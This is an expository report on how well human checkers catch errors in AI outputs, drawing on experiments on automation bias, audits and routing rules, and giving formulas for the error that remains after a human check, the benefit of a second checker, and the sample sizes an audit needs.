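Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, just over half, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Assuming every accepted alert without a cancer diagnosis was false, radiologists rejected 57% of the false alerts and 9% of the correct ones if 20 of those women had cancer, or 55% and 33% if 100 did. So they probably rejected a little over half of the false alerts, but they may have rejected anything from a few to a large share of the correct ones. The consensus conference then stopped 536 of the 873 apparently false alerts that radiologists had accepted.

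Much less is known about the more dangerous error, a cancer that the AI tags as normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, but the number they missed will become clear only as later cancers appear. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, almost twice the rate. That could mean the tag made radiologists less watchful. However, they sent about 5% of tagged examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, which suggests they did not simply accept the tag. The difference may also have other causes, since there were so few cancers and radiologists chose their own software.

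The Swedish dispatch trial shows only the net effect of overruling the AI. If dispatchers had always followed the tool, they would have been right 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%. They overruled it in 19.1% of cases, and in those cases their choices were right about 20 percentage points less often than the tool's. They must have corrected some of its mistakes, but they more often rejected correct advice.

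The tool also showed dispatchers its confidence level, which should have helped them decide when to overrule it. Its recommendations were right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Dispatchers followed them almost equally often in both cases, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time.

Researchers have planted wrong AI outputs in experiments with old mammograms and other test cases to measure directly how well people catch errors. They cannot do this with real patients or real reports of child abuse.

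## How often do people accept wrong AI output in experiments?

In an experiment with planted errors, researchers choose cases whose right answers they already know, such as old mammograms with a confirmed diagnosis. Participants judge each case with advice they are told comes from an AI, and some of that advice is deliberately wrong. Researchers often write the advice themselves instead of using an AI, so they can control how often it is wrong and in what way. They then count how many of the errors participants catch.

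People also make mistakes without advice, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose 50% of participants get a case wrong after wrong advice, and 30% of a similar group get it wrong with no advice. The advice accounts for 20 percentage points of the errors, not 50:

effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

Some experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice instead. If 10% get the case wrong after correct advice, the gap is 40 points, but half of it comes from correct advice preventing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, compares physicians who received faulty advice from a language model with physicians who received advice without errors. The physicians could choose whether to use the model.

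Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it also makes participants look at the evidence, which many real checkers never do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of 37 studies of AI that explains its advice, reports that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Experiments that ask for an answer first will therefore tend to find less automation bias than those that show the advice from the start.

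### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 paid online research participants in the United States a task much like checking a single claim in a summary. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one figure supposedly extracted by an AI, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020. Participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect, using the table and a short list of rules on the same screen.

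The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number, such as one with confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
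| Real number that did not meet the written definitions | 31% |

The average detection rate was about 67%, assuming the four wrong figures were a mistyped number, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong category and one that broke the definitions. People were much better at catching errors they could see by comparing two numbers than errors they could recognise only by understanding a rule. Correct figures could also be hard to judge. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure for the phone company BlackBerry, because they needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

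Every participant saw an AI figure, so the experiment does not show how many of these mistakes people would have made with the table alone. Someone who misunderstood the definitions would probably have chosen the wrong number even without the AI figure, so the 31% reflects the difficulty of the task as well as any tendency to defer to the AI.

Half of the participants had to type the right number whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to click. Beck and colleagues emphasise that those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, which roughly cancelled out the effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and no effect appeared in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants. A service that is much more concerned about missed errors than false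 rejections should still avoid making corrections more work than approvals.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as patience. Beck and colleagues report that participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI, which suggests that ordinary online workers tend to trust AI.

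Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, but the incentive was weak. Only the most accurate 10% of participants would receive the £0.75 bonus, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant, on top of a £1.95 fee. The result provides little evidence of how a checker would behave if they could lose their job over a missed error.

The accuracy of the first three AI figures made no difference either. They were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. This is surprising, because someone who finds three wrong figures in a row has good reason to check the fourth more carefully. Participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI or judged each table separately. Some may not have noticed the early errors.

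### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The paper compares the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. In the five easier rounds, participants could verify the advice from the picture.

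When the AI's advice was wrong in these easier rounds, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of changing their answer to match it (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%). These predictions come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. The raw percentages are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

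Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They describe selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, would produce about 520 rounds with advice in total, and the researchers count 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice, which could explain the high rejection rates.

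The same problem affects the 8.3% and 18.2%. Participants whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer, so the share who gave up a right answer was probably higher among those who started with one.

The difference between the groups does not seem to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in AI and decision-making may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their own answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. The three years between the surveys also gave the cadets more time to become familiar with AI.

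Across all conditions, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The public also changed similar shares of their answers after advice from an AI (12.1%) and from a human analyst (11.1%). Some of what looks like automation bias in an experiment may be a readiness to follow any adviser.

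### Advice that fits a prejudice

In survey experiments on decisions in public administration, participants assessed a teacher's performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Researchers use the term selective adherence for following advice when it matches what one already believes. A single detection rate can hide this pattern, because a checker who catches half of all wrong predictions might catch 70% of those about one group and only 30% of those about another.

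The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for similar behaviour among professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for either a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

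About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

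Yet these professionals often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

An AI's influence on people's decisions can be weak and still do considerable harm if it is always in the same direction. If an AI raises the share of men chosen from 50% to 55%, 50 fewer women get a job in every 1,000 choices between a man and a woman. An auditor who looked only at how often people overruled the AI would miss this discrimination, because people would still overrule it often.

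The study's evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But in their analysis, people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so those preferences may have influenced the choices independently of the AI's advice.

A wrong output also means something different in this experiment. The generic AI was unfair but more accurate than the fair one (91 to 92% versus about 85% in cross-validation), so a lender who cared only about repayment had no financial reason to reject it. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness, so telling them that an AI might discriminate was not the same as telling them to correct it.

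In another hiring experiment, participants followed a biased AI much more closely. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that they showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI and used AI-written résumés so that they could control the amount of bias. The two experiments differ in their participants, their applicants and how they presented the advice, so professional experience alone cannot explain why one group followed the AI so much more closely.

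### Radiologists, doctors and passport officers

An experiment with radiologists is among the clearest demonstrations that skilled people can follow wrong advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in 2023 to read 50 mammograms. For each one, a supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

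| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. Part of the fall in accuracy may have occurred because correct suggestions improved the ratings in the first column. That does not explain why the very experienced did better than the inexperienced when the suggestions were wrong, since both groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A manager who tested both groups only on correct suggestions would conclude that they were equally good at checking.

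*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. Correct recommendations reportedly increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. The paper also notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

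Passport officers did not follow the pattern of detection improving with experience. When someone applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software compares the photograph with those already in the database and lists the closest matches. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explains that staff then check whether anyone on the list is the applicant, because a match could indicate identity fraud. Most of the listed faces belong to other people, so the officer's job is mostly to reject the software's suggestions.

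In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) found that participants made errors on more than half of the candidate lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Face recognition has improved since 2015, but better software may not make the officer's task easier, because the people it lists may look more like the applicant.

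### Are experts less prone to automation bias?

Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. These numbers are approximate, because their list of nine includes one study twice and their later breakdown adds up to ten. To explain the disagreement, they point to the participants and tasks in the studies that found bias. Five of these studies recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more studies recruited people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their usual tasks, such as labelling medical articles.

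Three studies of experts doing a realistic version of their own work found much weaker automation bias. All four studies that found no such bias also used experts on suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

The review also mentions another possible explanation and cannot separate the two. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events from incomplete information, and such predictions are hard for anyone to check. An online worker guessing whether a stranger will reoffend has little knowledge, little incentive and no way to check the advice, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan.

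The radiologists and passport officers made errors in their own fields, despite having relevant training and working on material they knew. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors but gave the officers no advantage over students. Experience seems to help when it improves a person's ability to judge the evidence, and daily practice may not improve the ability to match unfamiliar faces.

Low stakes only partly explain why people accept wrong AI output. The West Point cadets received a little course credit for completing the survey, however well they did, yet they followed wrong advice less often than the public. In Allegheny County the stakes were very high, but call screeners overrode only 43% of the wrong mandatory flags.

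There is a better argument that people miss more errors on unfamiliar tasks, if familiarity means being able to recognise the right answer and not just holding the relevant job. In the emissions experiment, the same participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions. Their incentives and profession were the same across those tables. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise say that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm too much or too little.

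Errors are unrealistically frequent in these experiments, which is a more serious problem for applying the results to a public service. Experimenters include many wrong outputs because measuring responses to rare ones takes many more judgments. If 100 people each judge 50 cases and 2% of the advice is wrong, the researchers observe only 100 responses to wrong advice. Even if these responses were independent, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 30% of the advice wrong, they would observe 1,500 responses, and the margin would be about 2.5 points.

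It would be natural to expect such frequent errors to exaggerate automation bias. The results suggest the opposite.

| Experiment | Checkers | Share of AI advice that was wrong | What people did with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | 6% of instructions | Followed 65% of it |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 30% of the last 40 suggestions | Gave a wrong rating in 55 to 80% of cases |
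| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and the public | About 50% | Switched to it in 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of cases |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | 57% of the scored figures | Accepted roughly a third of it |

People followed wrong advice most often in the experiments where wrong advice was least common. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove anything, and the figures for cadets and the public are low partly because those groups answered first. But the pattern fits a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

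A checker in a real service may see dozens of correct outputs before a wrong one, so laboratory detection rates could well be too high. The emissions experiment is some evidence against this, since three wrong figures at the start did not make participants more watchful. However, its task had only ten tables, so it could not show how someone checks after a month of seeing only correct output.

Experiments can also make checkers look worse than they are. A radiologist in a test has no earlier images, no colleague to ask and no patient who will suffer from a mistake. In Germany's PRAIM study, which involved real patients, radiologists formed their own view before any safety-net alert appeared, and they probably rejected more than half of the false alerts. Most of Dratsch's radiologists did worse, but their task was different, and the PRAIM result is no reason to assume that experts will catch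 nearly every error at work.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A checker who misses many errors may still be worth having if the final decisions are better than the AI's alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 85%, and the doctor using the AI diagnoses 80%. The doctor does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI does alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a similar pattern, in which joint decisions may be slightly better than human ones when the AI is more capable than people, but human involvement tends to reduce the AI's accuracy.

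In one randomised study, access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well by itself. A later trial, which gave physicians information in stages, found a modest improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study that recounts both trials, notes that benefits may be larger when physicians also receive training in AI. Researchers have also begun to test remedies for automation bias, such as the prompts to think again in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians.

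*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) still describes human-AI teams that outperform both the human and the AI alone as elusive. It suggests this is partly because people cannot recognise when an AI is wrong. The experiment measured fairness as well as accuracy. Forty-eight non-experts made simulated parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than when they worked alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations to remove bias, so the result does not show that people could correct biased AI advice.

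An average across experiments is also not enough to decide whether a particular service should keep its checkers. In most laboratory tasks the person and the AI see the same information, so a person who is less accurate than the AI can add little. The child protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied had information that the tool's risk score left out, which may be why they seem to have done better than the tool would have alone.

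## How much error remains after a human check?

Whether checkers make a service's outputs more accurate depends on four numbers: the AI's error rate (*e*), the detection rate (*d*), the false rejection rate (*f*) and the chance that a checker who rejects an output replaces it with a wrong one (*w*). Experiments often measure *d* and sometimes *f*, but a service also needs to know *w*, because detecting an error doesn't help if the replacement is also wrong.

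Some wrong outputs remain because the checker misses them, and these make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total. Others are the checker's own. The checker replaces *ed* outputs that were wrong and (1 − *e*)*f* that were right, and a share *w* of these replacements is wrong. Adding the two gives:

remaining error = *e*(1 − *d*) + *w*[*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Here are two invented services, each with 10,000 outputs. Both detection rates are within the range that experiments have measured.

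| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 4% | 0.2% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 70% | 30% |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong replacements (*w*) | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs before the check | 400 | 20 |
| Errors the checker misses | 120 | 14 |
| Outputs the checker replaces | 568 | 305 |
| Replacements that are wrong | 57 | 31 |
| Wrong outputs after the check | 177 (1.8%) | 45 (0.45%) |

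Human checking cuts the weaker AI's errors by more than half but more than doubles the stronger AI's errors. In the second service, the checkers catch six errors, but they also rewrite 299 correct outputs and introduce errors into about 30 of them.

### When checking helps

Checking helps if the remaining error is smaller than *e*. Putting the formula into that condition and cancelling the common terms gives:

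*ed*(1 − *w*) > (1 − *e*)*fw*

The left side is the share of outputs that the checker corrects, and the right side is the share that the checker changes from right to wrong. Per 10,000 outputs from the weaker AI, the checker corrects 252 and introduces errors into 29. For the stronger AI, the checker corrects about five and introduces errors into 30.

A more accurate AI makes the condition harder to meet because it leaves fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. With the second service's checkers, checking helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time. At an error rate of 0.2%, even checkers who caught every error would make things worse, since they would fix 18 outputs and spoil 30. They would do better to reject fewer correct outputs. If they brought *f* below about 0.5%, checking would help even if they caught only 30% of errors.

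Using one *w* for both kinds of rejection is a simplification. The cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, so replacements for wrong outputs may fail more often than replacements for right ones. The difference is greatest with yes-or-no outputs, such as whether two photographs show the same person, because rejecting an answer always corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right. The remaining error is then *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. With the weaker AI's figures, that is 4.1%, slightly worse than with no check. A service can reduce this harm by sending rejected outputs to someone else for a decision, as Germany's breast screening programme does with its consensus conferences.

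People have made a good AI's results worse in practice too. In a study of lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They must have rejected at least about 15% of its correct predictions, and more if they caught any of its errors. Official Atlantic hurricane track forecasts were also less accurate than Google's model at most lead times in 2025, but the forecasters were combining many sources, so the formula does not describe their work.

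The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a break-even point in minutes:

lowest error rate worth checking = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair)

If checking an output takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes 10 and a missed error wastes 600 minutes later on, checking saves time only when the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. In a safety-critical service, a missed error can waste far more time. If it wasted 60,000 minutes, checking would save time even if only one output in 10,000 were wrong. But Lijo assumes that repairs always succeed, so the formula for remaining error is still needed to determine whether the checkers do more good than harm.

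### Adding a second checker

A service may add a second checker to catch more errors. If each person misses 30% of wrong outputs and their misses are unrelated, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If the second person trusts the first and approves whatever the first approved, the pair still misses 30%.

Most pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Engineers who assess human error in nuclear power plants use five standard levels of dependence, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, express in one formula. For two checkers who each miss a share *m* of errors, with a degree of dependence *a*, it becomes:

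errors both miss = *m* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*]

| Level of dependence | *a* | Chance that the second checker misses an error the first missed | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| Low | 5% | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 14% | 40% | 12% |
| High | 50% | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 30% |

These percentages help show how quickly the benefit disappears, but nobody documented a basis for them, and the 1983 handbook that introduced them recommended revising them. Yang and Park's estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures. The estimates also concern successive actions by one operator, so they may not apply to two checkers.

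Two people can miss the same error because one has seen the other's answer or because the evidence is faint for both. Hiding the first person's answer removes only the first cause. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the effect of hiding it among 1,119,191 women in England. For 34.2% of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second agreed an estimated 69.8% of the time when the decision was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible. If the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

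Seeing the first decision therefore seems to have made readers more likely to agree to a recall, but not noticeably more likely to miss a cancer. Overall cancer detection was similar in both groups. Screening centres chose their own procedures, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme that had no one to settle disagreements. Screening there found 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first decision and 76% when they could.

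Hiding the first person's answer from the second worked well in the laboratory. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who searched separately found 71% between them, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. Cymek also describes an experiment in a simulated chemical plant where pairs monitored automation at the same time. Together, they did not cross-check significantly more of its decisions than one person did alone.

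A second checker usually catches some missed errors but also adds false rejections. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82 but recalled 530 women who did not have cancer.

### Choosing which outputs to check

With a routing rule, which sends only some outputs to a person, the detection rate has two parts:

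overall detection rate = share of wrong outputs sent to a checker × detection rate among them

Sending checkers only the outputs that are more likely to be wrong can reduce errors, even when checking every output would add them. Suppose a rule sends 500 of the stronger AI's 10,000 outputs to the checkers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The error rate among these 500 is 3%, above the break-even point of 1.1%. After the check, about 17 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, compared with 20 if nobody checks anything and 45 if the same people check everything.

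Routing by confidence sends people the outputs that the model rates as least certain. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time. When the model's confidence was high, participants were right less often than the model, even though they could see its estimate.

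Accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. On the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference. Involving people helps less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work between people and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

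People can fail to correct an AI's errors even when the right cases are sent to them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence items that went to people, but participants who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

The amount of review needed also depends on more than a model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach a reliability target of 76%, while the other needed review of 29.6% to reach the same target.

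Routing by risk sends reviewers the cases where past records suggest errors are likely, or where an error would do the most harm. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on applications for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. A statistical model ranked households by their risk of a payment error, but did not show reviewers where to look. A hypothetical AI tool flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, reviews based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as those that combined the scores with AI flags.

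Much of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. It assumed that reviewers needed five minutes to check a flag and corrected 80% of the real errors they examined. Without flags, it assumed that they needed 10 minutes to check one part of a file and had a 50% chance of correcting its errors. The AI tool was also simulated, and it could not flag a job that the applicant had never disclosed, although a risk model might still rank that household highly.

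Routing a random sample to people finds few errors. Of 500 random outputs from the stronger AI, about one would be wrong, compared with 15 of the 500 chosen by the rule in the example. But a random sample reveals errors that the other rules miss, including those a model makes with high confidence. States draw a random sample of SNAP households every month, and auditors reopen the files and interview the participants again. These audits provide the training data for the risk models.

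### When the same rule selects different cases

A confidence rule can depend heavily on how engineers set up the model. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, tested this with 1,200 questions that members of parliament asked the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008. GPT-4o sorted the questions into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders.

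The study compared eight configurations of the same model. Some included worked examples in the instructions, and some asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of questions received different labels in different configurations. Even with unchanged settings, 5.4% of questions changed label at least once over five runs.

Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a reviewer. Depending on the configuration, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs.

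| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of outputs not sent for review | 83.6% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration, about 65% of the wrong labels would have reached a reviewer. With step-by-step reasoning, the rule selected only about 11 outputs for review, so at most 3% of the wrong labels could have reached a reviewer.

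The way Yorke extracted the scores may explain much of this difference. Each score was the highest probability the model gave any topic code at one point in its text. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the answer. A service that made the same mistake might send only a few cases for review and conclude that its AI was doing well.

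Sending a reviewer only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have missed about half of the default configuration's errors. Those errors were on 191 questions where all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Like two checkers who trust each other, configurations of one model do not check each other independently.

The study covers one task and one older model, and Yorke still had usable results for only eight of the original 17 configurations. Some of the human labels are debatable. For example, the coders put a question about a women's refuge under law and crime, while three configurations put it under social welfare. No reviewers took part, so the results show which outputs could have reached a reviewer but not what the reviewer would have done with them.

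### How many cases a team can check

A routing rule also has to send no more cases than the team can handle:

cases per day = number of checkers × minutes each spends checking ÷ minutes per case

Six people who each spend six hours a day checking can review 270 cases a day at eight minutes per case. If the service produces 2,000 outputs a day, a rule that selects 0.9% of them gives the team 18 cases to check, and one that selects 41% gives it 820. To check all 820, the team could spend only about 2.6 minutes on each.

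Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that when reviewers have more work than time, some outputs go unreviewed or each one gets a less thorough review. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have less time for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring may not solve the problem for long if the workload keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, a fully occupied team that doubles in size will be fully occupied again after 2.6 years. Naito has in mind systems such as patent offices, where anyone can submit more work. The argument applies less to a screening programme that decides how many people to invite.

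Checks can also become less independent when staff are short of time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks of medicines, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already had information from the first, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses worked this way partly because they were short of staff and time. Some also saw little point in repeating a familiar check.

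### What an audit can show

To find out how much error remains, auditors can examine a random sample of final outputs. If 1% of all outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 4.9% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So if auditors find no errors in 300 outputs, they can put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. For any sample of *n* outputs without an error:

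upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the error rate is below 0.2%, auditors need to check about 1,500 outputs without finding an error. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. If they find three errors in 300 outputs, their best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they miss 30% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4%. Auditors should therefore work from the original evidence and have more time per case than the checkers did. In SNAP, auditors who only reread the file would still miss a job that the applicant had not disclosed, which is one reason to repeat the interview.

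A low overall limit can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of cases involve people who need an interpreter, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if auditors find no errors in those 15, the upper limit on the group's error rate is 18%, so auditors who are concerned about the group should sample it separately. They should also start a new count whenever the model or its configuration changes, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

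Auditors can measure the checkers' detection rate by sampling the AI's outputs before the check and seeing what the checkers did with the wrong ones, but not by auditing only the final outputs. If the AI is wrong 0.2% of the time, they would need to examine about 15,000 outputs to find 30 errors. A service with a very accurate AI can measure detection with much less work by giving its checkers test cases with planted errors.

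## Why do checkers miss errors, and what helps them?

If an AI is wrong 0.2% of the time, a checker who reviews 100 of its outputs a day will encounter about one error in a working week. People miss errors partly because they are so rare, but also because the AI's answer influences how they read the evidence, their jobs reward quick acceptance, and their skills fade when software does the first pass. Each cause needs a different remedy, and most remedies take time or lose some of the AI's correct advice.

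### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did (reported in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

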